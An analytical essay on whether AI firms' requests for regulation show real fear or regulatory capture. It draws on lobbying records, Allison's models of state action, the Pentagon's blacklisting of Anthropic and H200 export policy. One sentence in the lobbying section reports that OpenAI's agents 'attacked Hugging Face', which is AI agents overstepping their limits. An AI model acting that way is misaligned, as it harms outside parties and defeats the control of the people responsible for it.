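On 30 November 2026 Amodei asked Congress for binding rules on companies like his own, and Altman and Brockman asked for shared limits on the most capable systems. Such a request would be evidence that a company fears its technology if the rules were a sacrifice, but rules can also benefit the companies they bind. Regulatory capture is therefore a confound, because a company that wanted only protection from competitors might make the same request.

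### How a rule can pay

Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever a company's size. Suppose an annual audit costs every AI developer $20 million. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $68 billion a year (Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue), but 40% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. If the audit drives the start-up out of business, the large company may gain more from the start-up's former customers than it spends on its own audit.

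Licences keep competitors out more directly. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks made a similar complaint in August when he called federal testing of AI models a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Long delays in testing would do most harm to a company with only one product.

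A federal law can also override stricter state laws (*preemption*). A company facing tough rules in California and New York might campaign for a mild national law, which would look like a request for more regulation but could leave the company with less.

Finally, a rule that slows every company can spare them all an expensive race. Anthropic, for example, spends most of its computing budget on training, research and internal use. If AI companies agreed among themselves to do less research, they would risk prosecution under antitrust law, but a statute could legally impose the same limit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accuses Amodei of seeking regulation for this purpose, though it says he may also have benevolent intentions.

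### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why such mixed motives are common. His article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, in the magazine *Regulation*, described laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors on Sundays. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

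American meat inspection had a similar mix of supporters. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), a partisan newsletter article, recounts that the big Chicago meatpackers had backed federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets. When Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* horrified the public in 1906, the packers fought successfully to have the Treasury pay for inspection, but they did not oppose inspection itself.

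In Yandle's account, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them for profit. An AI executive who asks for regulation can have both kinds of motive. The net-cost formula treats his commercial gain as a side benefit. If that gain exceeds what the rule costs him, we can't infer his beliefs from his request. He may still be sincere, since "a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist" (Goble, 2026, *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*).

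Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that an executive holds the hazard belief, and that people with the belief are five times as likely as others to ask for a rule. The executive's request raises the probability to 68%. If the analyst then learns that the rule would be profitable and cuts the ratio to 1.1, the probability falls to 32%, close to where it started. Critics who conclude from the commercial gain alone that the executive is insincere are putting the probability well below 30%, which the gain doesn't justify.

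Four tests can help to recover some evidence from such requests.

| Test | Answer that favours the hazard belief | How a self-interested firm might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cost its advocate more than its rivals? | Yes, after subtracting side benefits | It expects lawmakers to weaken the rule |
| Does private lobbying match public speech? | Yes, the firm's lobbyists ask for equally strict rules | The rule is profitable, so the firm wants it in private too |
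| Does the firm support rules that hurt it alone? | Yes, and the rules could actually pass | It expects the rules to fail and wants the credit |
| Does it obey the rule before anyone forces it to? | Yes, in full, while its rivals do not | It had a commercial reason to comply anyway |

### Who would pay for the November proposals

Amodei proposed that companies assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and that government agencies or licensed organisations also test the models. He wanted evaluators embedded in every frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee. Companies would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors. The government could block the training, internal use or release of any model that presented an unacceptable risk.

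Anthropic's support for mandatory risk assessments and audits is weak evidence that it fears advanced AI. It already publishes long risk reports and lets outsiders test its models, so a law would mainly require other companies to catch up.

Embedded evaluators are more expensive. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as one. If so, $200 million a year is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue, but it would be 40% for a company with $500 million in revenue. Critics also suspect that Anthropic would have friends among the inspectors. Sacks called METR, an evaluator that Amodei had suggested, "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Influence over the inspectors would be another side benefit, and Amodei's proposal would reduce it only if the government chose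 the inspectors or licensed them strictly.

The waiting period could hurt Anthropic much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that such a wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain. A company that relies heavily on its own models for research would lose the most, and Anthropic says that Claude already leads 26% of its AI development work.

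But Anthropic could still sell its new model during the wait, and its American competitors would have to wait too. The delay would instead help Chinese companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, notes that Amodei's law would bind only American laboratories, and that one index puts Moonshot's latest model 0.6 points behind OpenAI's best. A company interested only in sales would be reluctant to give such a competitor extra months, unless it expected the government to hold that competitor back in some other way.

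The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei endorsed three bills that would tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, as OpenAI also has. Anthropic sells neither, so Nvidia and other suppliers would bear most of the cost while Anthropic's Chinese competitors fell behind. Commercial interest could therefore explain Amodei's support, but so could fear that an authoritarian state would build advanced AI first. His support is almost no evidence for either explanation over the other.

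The power to block training offers a better way to tell a cartel from a worried company, because a cartel would want to hold challengers back. Amodei claims to want the reverse. In a post that The Code preserves, he wrote that Anthropic would prefer to slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". Under his November plan, an agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate safeguards. The leading company would reach each threshold first, so it would be the first the agency could stop. But if Anthropic had already developed the required safeguards, the agency might let Anthropic through and stop everyone else. Amodei has not yet written the details that would show which companies the plan would hold back.

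Of the proposals, blocking power also comes closest to a rule that could hurt Anthropic alone. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Amodei, its chief executive, therefore has good reason to fear that officials would use a new power against his company first. He asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, which would reduce that risk but not remove it.

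Altman and Brockman committed themselves to much less. They proposed limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold. They suggested basing the thresholds on *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so whoever chooses these can influence where a threshold falls.

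The two principles included no figure for any limit and named no enforcer. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit. A company gives up nothing by endorsing a limit without a number, even if it expects to be the one the limit eventually stops. OpenAI did publish a chart of how its models' perplexity had improved over time, which it described as competitively sensitive. The chart gave rivals something useful, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI believes than the two principles are, though it could also impress investors.

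### Sacks's objection and the size thresholds

Sacks objected to Amodei's plan on the day it appeared. According to VandeHei and Allen, he called its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly if they sell only one family of models. He said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A company that adapts 50 models for 50 customers might need 50 assessments, rather than the one needed by a company that sells the same model to everybody.

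The objection depends on whom a law covers. Illinois's SB 315 applies only to companies with more than $500 million of revenue. For a company at that threshold, the $20 million audit in the earlier example costs 4% of revenue, and the start-up that would have paid 40% is exempt. California's SB 53 covers only developers who train a model with more than 10^26 *floating-point operations* (FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs), and its heaviest duties apply only above the same revenue threshold.

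Amodei somewhat overstated these exemptions when he wrote that SB 53 leaves out smaller companies "completely". A developer with less revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a report on it and notify the state of serious incidents. But only the larger developers face the fines, so the law is still a poor tool for driving start-ups out of business.

Sacks has a better case against a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October. The draft defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. He puts today's leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If training compute were the only criterion, the bill would cover many companies whose models are far behind the frontier.

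The computing threshold may not be the draft's only criterion. Anthropic's public framework of June 2026 used the same threshold but also required a developer to have more than $500 million in AI revenue or to spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic describes the draft as a translation of that framework. If the draft kept the financial criterion, most start-ups would be exempt no matter how much computing they used.

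Even then, Sacks's warning in October that the bill would "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley would have some merit. A company that triples its revenue every year grows from $50 million to $500 million in just over two years. It would then have to pay for evaluators out of far less revenue than Anthropic has. Lawmakers could deal with this by charging each company in proportion to its revenue. Anthropic would then pay more than its smaller rivals, so supporting such a rule would be much better evidence of its sincerity than supporting a flat requirement.

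Sacks and Anthropic disagree less than their language suggests. In the same post, he conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is also a venture capitalist, and people who invest in start-ups benefit when those companies can comply cheaply. As before, that interest does not show that he is wrong or insincere.

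Critics can also judge Amodei by his position on legal liability. Townhall pointed out in September that his first essay on pacing did not mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so could cost Anthropic more than a start-up. In November, according to thezvi, he wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. A company seeking regulation for its own advantage would usually want that protection. His rejection of it is evidence against regulatory capture, but only modest evidence, because existing law already makes Anthropic liable and he offered only to leave that law alone.

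### What the lobbyists asked for

Lobbying records are useful because companies often ask for more precise things in private than in public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides some guidance on what to look for. The paper reviews theories of regulatory capture and draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how.

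The experts worried mostly that industry would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals and neglected others. This is nearly the opposite of Sacks's fear that heavy rules would shut out start-ups. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some issues and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information that reaches officials. Officials' deference to high-status people and influence over the media were mentioned by seven each. These counts reflect what a small group of experts had noticed or suspected, and don't measure how often each method succeeds. Still, they suggest that an analyst should look for what a company's lobbyists took out of a rule as well as what they put in.

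In May 2023, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects. The following month, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the EU AI Act. The version the European Parliament approved that same month did not treat them that way, though it gave their developers some duties.

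The two positions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's public text also said that models below a significant capability threshold should not face burdensome licences and audits. OpenAI was therefore asking for strict rules on systems that did not exist and lighter ones on the products it was selling. Making that request in 2023 did not hurt its business, whatever it believed about superintelligence.

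The companies differed more clearly over California's bills. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the most expensive models, and said such rules belonged in federal law. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. The governor vetoed it. The following year OpenAI warned lawmakers that SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation" (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*), referring to the environmental law that developers blame for years of delay in building homes.

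Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but said the law would only formalise what it and other AI companies already did. If so, the law required little change from Anthropic, and the endorsement is weak evidence that the company feared advanced AI. OpenAI's opposition to the law is equally weak evidence that OpenAI was unafraid, since it may have expected stricter laws to follow.

OpenAI later changed its position. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national regulation and, according to Malone News, endorsed four pending California bills. By then its own agents had attacked Hugging Face and public opinion had moved, so OpenAI might have become more frightened or merely more exposed to criticism. An earlier 2026 OpenAI framework is slight evidence for the second explanation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework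 specified preemption of state law far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that would make federal regulation work.

Anthropic's private lobbying matched its public position in 2025. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company was urging members of Congress that May to vote against a federal ban on state AI regulation. Amodei made the same case in the New York Times a few days later. The lobbying angered White House officials and hurt Anthropic's standing with them at a time when most technology executives were courting them.

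Public statements and lobbying matched less well in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. The draft bill that the company's lobbyists circulated in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Under the draft, the government could have stopped a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

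thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who objected that officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the disaster, and that the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to block dangerous models than it is under existing law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said some members of Congress would not pass a bill that left the states unconstrained, and promised to revise the preemption language.

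Anthropic had another reason to limit the government's power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft weaker than a rival bill, but observed that even someone who took safety seriously might want a weak shutdown power if they expected a hostile president to abuse it. After the suspension in June, Anthropic's policy team could reasonably expect such abuse. The draft is therefore good evidence that the team feared the government, but weaker evidence that it did not fear AI. Still, people who thought extinction was a serious possibility would probably have accepted more risk of political abuse to get an effective shutdown power.

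Six weeks later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He may have changed his mind after the criticism, or he and his lobbyists may have wanted different things all along. A new draft from the same lobbyists that included the powers described in the essay would be better evidence of the company's position than a third essay.

### Political money

The companies and their leaders have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes separate state rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

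Anthropic's donation was less than one day of its revenue at the end of 2025, when it was earning $9 billion a year. It could easily afford this much to promote a rule it expected to profit from, so the amount is little evidence of fear. But the donation shows that the company was willing to fight better-funded opponents for regulation, which suggests its public support wasn't only for show.

Brockman's actions are harder to interpret. He helped fund a group's campaign against the author of a state safety law, and a year later he signed an essay asking for limits on superintelligence. He might want one national standard, or think that present systems need little regulation but future ones need a lot. He might also have changed his mind in 2026. An analyst could learn which is true by watching whether he keeps funding the group if it opposes a federal bill containing the limits he proposed.

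Meta put $65 million into its own political effort for the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million of it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Voters had grown more worried about AI, and Meta may have stopped paying for a campaign it expected to lose. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show that Meta itself had grown more worried.

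### Obeying before the law requires it

In September Sacks told Amodei and Altman that if their unreleased models were frightening, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (full post in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). The challenge is fair, but Sacks weakened it in the same post by saying that slowing down would be good business, because the companies faced huge liability for cyberattacks and customers disliked unpredictable models. If he is right, a company that only wanted profit would also slow down, so slowing down would not prove that a company was sincere.

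A frightened company might also hesitate to go first, like the one in the earlier example that refused a $50 billion pause unless its rivals stopped too. An analyst should therefore expect either kind of company to follow its own proposals only in part. Anthropic has delayed training its next model and adopted a 14-day waiting period, though it wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. According to Calvin, whose complaints appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company also wrote a separate, weaker safety framework to meet legal requirements, with nothing binding on its internal use of models.

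Anthropic's record on embedded evaluators is better. Amodei committed the company to them on 12 September, before the White House accord asked for anything similar and without waiting for competitors, though OpenAI promised to match him almost at once. Thezvi reports that the evaluators have had less access than an employee would, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Still, Anthropic accepted a burden and some risk of embarrassment that no law required. After that, a law that made its rivals do the same would add little to its burden and might help it. The September commitment is therefore better evidence of what Amodei believes than his November request to Congress.

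## Government acts, agency rivalry and routine

Amodei could commit Anthropic to embedded evaluators largely on his own authority, but few government acts have a single author. A president announces a policy, a department drafts the order, lawyers choose the statute, and officials who may never have met the president carry it out. If an analyst treats the result as one person's considered choice, details that nobody thought about can look like evidence of a belief.

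### Three accounts of the same act

The political scientist Graham Allison examined this problem in his study of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The study, published as an article in 1969 and as a book in 1971, offers three accounts of why states act as they do.

The single-actor account treats the state as one reasoning person. The analyst looks for the goal that an act would serve best and concludes that the state had that goal. In the routine account, organisations produce the act by following *standard operating procedures*, which let thousands of people work together without deciding everything afresh. On this account, an organisation's current behaviour is the best guide to what it will do next. In the bargaining account, officials with different jobs and interests push for different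 things, and the result may be a compromise that none of them wanted.

The accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same event. On 4 October 1962 American intelligence chiefs decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where they suspected missiles. The flight that found them took place ten days later, on 14 October. Under the single-actor account, the delay suggests that Washington was not very worried. Allison explained the delay with the routine account, in which organisations divide up the work of government and each defends its own share. The State Department feared the outcry if Cuba shot down a U-2 and pressed for less risky ways to look, while the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly.

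### How routine looked like strategy

The Soviet missile sites puzzled American analysts because the crews had not protected the launchers against attack, yet had brought a spare missile for every two launchers. The spares, a third of the original deployment, seemed useless because the Americans would destroy an unprotected site before anyone could reload. They made sense only if Moscow planned a surprise attack, in which the crews might have time to fire twice. An analyst using the single-actor account could therefore have taken the spares as evidence that the Soviet Union meant to strike first.

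Allison argued that the crews built in Cuba what they built at home. They put four launchers at each medium-range site because that was the standard number. They brought spares because units in the western Soviet Union had them, and they did not protect the launchers because Soviet rocket troops had never protected any. If the crews would have brought spares whatever the leaders in Moscow intended, the spares had a likelihood ratio of 1 and were no evidence of a planned first strike.

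Yesin (2013), who served as a lieutenant with the missile troops in Cuba, describes a similar failure in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*. The units brought camouflage nets designed for Russia's coniferous forests, but they had to hide their equipment among palms 10 to 20 metres apart. To keep the operation secret, the General Staff had let only a few officers plan it. None was a missile specialist, and they assumed that standard nets would do. CIA analysts then recognised one site because its layout matched photographs of missile units in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev had planned to keep the missiles secret until he announced them in November, when it would be too late to stop him, but an observer who assumed careful planning might have concluded that Moscow wanted the Americans to see them.

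Yesin's account also shows that habit does not explain everything. The crews arranged their equipment in a line because they could not raise the missiles any other way. He also blames haste. The leadership had set a deadline of 1 November, which he calls unrealistic, and the men worked 16 to 18 hours a day in heavy rain with too few digging machines. The deadline is evidence that Soviet leaders put speed ahead of concealment, or at least did not notice that the two conflicted.

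After Kennedy announced the discovery, the crews hung more nets, painted the missile covers and did more of the work at night. They could evidently have hidden the sites better earlier. The change is better evidence of what Moscow wanted than the earlier neglect is, because someone had to interrupt the routine to make it.

Routine actions can mislead another government during a crisis. On 27 October an American U-2 on a long-planned flight to collect air samples strayed into Soviet airspace. The American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear missiles because standing alert procedures required them to. Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether the flight was a provocation and pointed out that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, but no senior official in Washington had chosen to send such a signal.

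### Why observers see too much planning

Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* argued in 1968 that governments regularly make this kind of mistake. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise one of his hypotheses as a tendency to exaggerate the "centralized, disciplined, coordinated character of others' behavior". Officials see the quarrels and muddles in their own government every day, but they usually see only the finished policies of other governments.

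For example, Washington might ban one AI supplier, permit the sale of one chip and forbid the sale of another. If different offices made these decisions for different reasons, a Chinese official who looks for a plan connecting all three is looking for something that doesn't exist. The decisions are evidence of what several groups of officials wanted, but even together they are weak evidence of what the president believes.

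Allison's accounts also have a weakness. According to separate notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, any outcome could be the choice of a rational agent with suitable goals and beliefs, so an analyst never has to explain it by routine. Soviet planners may have deliberately ordered standard sites because trained crews could build them fastest. Armstrong and Mindermann raised the same problem about inferring what people want from what they do.

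The best reply is that the accounts lead to different predictions about other cases. If the spare missiles in Cuba were part of a plan for a surprise attack from the island, units outside that plan should not have had spares, but units in the western Soviet Union did. The spares are therefore not evidence of such a plan, though Moscow may still have had one. An analyst of AI policy can make the same comparison by checking how an agency treats technologies that nobody considers decisive.

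Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three accounts and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". The accounts are therefore safer to use as a list of questions than as theories that yield firm predictions.

Another political scientist, Stephen Krasner, objected in 1972 that Allison made presidents look too weak, since they choose the senior officials and can overrule them. Kennedy's experience partly supports both men. During the crisis he wanted the State Department to discuss with Turkey the removal of American missiles based there. A week later, the department had asked its own ambassadors for their views but had not spoken to the Turks. Kennedy did get the missiles out early the next year. A president can overcome a department's habits, but only by spending time on the matter, which he can do for very few matters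 at once.

### Strategic Computing and the Japanese threat

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, announced a programme called Strategic Computing. The programme spent about $1 billion over ten years on AI and the computers needed to run it. DARPA promised three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

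Japan's trade ministry had begun its Fifth Generation project the year before, hoping to build computers that could reason. American supporters of Strategic Computing pointed to the Japanese project when they asked for money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, lists anxiety about Japanese domination of AI among the motives for the programme, along with the desire for new military capabilities and opportunities for private companies.

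A Soviet analyst reading DARPA's plan in 1984 could have concluded that the US government expected intelligent machines to decide the next war. The plan came from a military agency, described machines that would see and reason, and had substantial funding.

But DARPA had been paying for AI research since the 1960s, and it would have wanted more money even if Japan had never announced anything. In their 2002 history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman write that Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, mainly wanted to advance the underlying technology, while Robert Cooper, the director, insisted on military applications because he had to persuade Congress. The vehicle and the pilot's assistant are therefore better evidence of what Cooper thought Congress would fund than of what Kahn expected AI to do.

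The appeal to Japan is also poor evidence of the superweapon belief. Japan was an ally, and its project was civilian. Americans who feared the project were mostly afraid of losing the computer industry, as they feared losing the car industry. That fear fits the general-purpose belief better. Many computer scientists sincerely had it, but DARPA had a reason to repeat it even if its own officials did not share it.

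Strategic Computing's budget suggests that the enthusiasm had not spread far. The programme received about $100 million a year, less than 0.05% of a defence budget that exceeded $200 billion. By contrast, the United States spent roughly $30 billion over a decade on the defence against nuclear missiles that President Reagan proposed in March 1983. If the White House thought one technology would decide the contest with the Soviet Union, it was probably missile defence. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the few AI researchers in 1983 might not have been able to use much more money.

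AI Now calls the programme "universally acknowledged as a failure", which is slightly overstated, because it also supported useful work on parallel computers. The results aren't evidence of what officials believed at the start. Their successors' decisions are more informative. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and sharply cut its spending on AI. The enthusiasm belonged to particular officials, and an outsider who attributed it to "the United States" would have been wrong about most of the government in 1983 and about the computing office in 1987.

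### Tests for a government's acts

*New money.* Public budgets usually change little from year to year, so a large increase needs an explanation. The analyst should first check that the money is new. If a government announces a $10 billion AI programme, but $8 billion of it was in last year's budget under other names, only $2 billion is new. What the government cut to fund that $2 billion also matters, because departments care about their share of the budget, and taking money from a powerful one is harder than giving more to all of them. Allison noted that the Air Force protested against Kennedy's first defence budget, which gave it about 4% more money but a smaller share of the total.

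A speech about AI takes a head of government less than an hour, and someone else writes it. A social media post takes even less time. Repeated meetings and personal decisions about dull details, such as electricity permits or security clearances, take more time, so they are stronger evidence that the leader thinks the subject is important.

Almost every agency wants more money and authority, so a request for either is weak evidence of what its officials believe about AI. An action against the agency's own interest would be stronger evidence, such as an air force offering to give up aircraft to pay for computing, or an agency asking the president to move its AI programme to a rival that could run it better.

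Agency rivalry is a less likely explanation for a conclusion when agencies that normally compete reach it from different information. The analyst has to check that they reached it separately, because if the president ordered them all to agree, their agreement is evidence only of his view.

When an agency departs from routine, such as by using a law for the first time or skipping a review it always conducts, someone senior has probably pushed for it. That shows that somebody cared about the outcome, but not whether they acted out of fear, ambition or anger.

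*Persistence after a change of officials.* Patell and Guest treat changes of personnel as a problem for governments that want others to trust their promises. Analysts can use these changes as tests. If a new administration with different donors and advisers keeps an expensive policy, the belief behind it is probably not limited to a few people. But programmes also survive because nobody bothers to end them, so a policy that the new administration had to renew is better evidence than one that continued by default.

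### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which relays Anthropic's account to the court. Later that year it gave Anthropic awards worth up to $200 million and also chose Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

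On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Nolan reports. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive remedy was reasonably available, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. His department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

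Hegseth had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California blocked one designation on 26 March and struck it down in August. The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

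Ordinary procurement concerns explain the start of the dispute well. A military buyer does not want a supplier to decide which missions its software can be used for, even if the software only writes reports or draws maps. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) summarises the government's argument that Anthropic's limits created uncertainty about how the Pentagon could use Claude and might disable systems during operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

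OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced within hours of the February ban, supports the same conclusion. Altman said it included principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. The contract allowed all lawful uses and treated these principles as part of existing law and policy. The Pentagon apparently objected less to the limits than to letting a company set and enforce them.

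Procurement explains the designation less well. If the Pentagon only disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have ended the contract and bought from the other three companies. Instead, it made Anthropic the first American company to receive this label publicly, under statutes meant to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration. The Pentagon did have a practical reason to go further, because ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from the software that defence contractors use. The appeals court also accepted that a "clean break" would avoid a slow and uncertain review of each system.

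The courts disagreed about whether the government's motives were political. The California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The majority in Washington found no such connection, because the Pentagon had continued to seek Anthropic's business throughout the company's years of public advocacy. It also wrote that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The order of events somewhat favours a political explanation, because Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment four days before Hegseth signed the finding meant to justify it.

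A belief in decisive AI is harder to find in this record. A government that held the superweapon belief would not want a company to have a veto over its most important weapon. But it would also be reluctant to give up one of the best models available, and it would have more reason to take control of Anthropic than to stop buying from it. The designation left Anthropic free to build stronger models and sell them to almost anyone else. The ban does not show that the Pentagon thought AI was unimportant either, because it had three other suppliers and could bear the loss.

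The tests lead to a similar conclusion. The dispute brought no new money for AI. The president was personally involved, but mainly through a post that took little time. The Pentagon acted against its own interest by giving up a tool it had praised, but it was defending its authority over operations, which military departments guard closely. The designation was a clear departure from routine. The officials responsible have not changed, so the test of persistence cannot be applied yet. The government's continued defence of the ban in court is weak evidence because its lawyers routinely defend its decisions.

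Not all of the department behaved as if Anthropic were a danger, either. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, and by June the agency's director was describing what Mythos had done to its classified systems. One part of the department had evidently been studying Anthropic's strongest model while another was removing Claude. The most likely explanation of the dispute is a contest over who sets the rules for military software, which political hostility made much worse. The dispute's likelihood ratio for the superweapon belief over the general-purpose belief is probably close to 1.

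Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of its convictions. Its executives said that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the contract was worth. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had since passed $900 billion, but Anthropic could not have known this in February. But its two remaining limits concerned what people would do with Claude, so they show little about whether it feared that AI would escape human control.

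### Selling the H200 to China

The H200 is an Nvidia AI chip from the generation before Blackwell. The Commerce Department has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it normally refused licences for chips as powerful as the H200. Trump changed that policy in three steps.

| Date | Official act | Motives to subtract | What the remainder favours |
|---|---|---|---|
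| October 2022 and October 2023 | Commerce restricts advanced AI chips and presumes that it will refuse licences for China | Wider authority for Commerce | Superweapon belief, or a narrower fear of better conventional weapons |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, with 25% going to the United States, but excludes Blackwell and its successor, Rubin | Revenue, better relations with Beijing, Nvidia's lobbying | General-purpose or limited-impact belief |
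| 13 January 2026 | Commerce agrees to consider licences case by case, with limits on performance and quantity | Commerce keeps its say over every sale | General-purpose belief, with some wish to stay ahead |
| 14 January 2026 | Trump imposes a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips | Revenue | Almost nothing |

The January rule required laboratories in the United States to test the chips before they went to China. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so bringing them to America for testing made them imports, which the government could tax. An outsider might take the testing requirement as a sign of concern about security, but as with the spare missiles in Cuba, a detail that looks strategic may have a much duller explanation.

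The limits on performance are more informative. Commerce rates a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a rating of about 15,800. The new ceiling was 21,000, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000. A Chinese buyer could therefore match one B200 on this measure with 2.3 H200s, but would spend more on electricity and equipment.

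Holding back Blackwell while selling the H200 makes Chinese computing more expensive without preventing it, though the Commerce Department did cap a company's sales of a chip to China at half of its sales of that chip to American customers. A government might do this if it wanted to earn money from a rival while keeping a comfortable lead. The policy is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that whoever develops advanced AI first wins everything.

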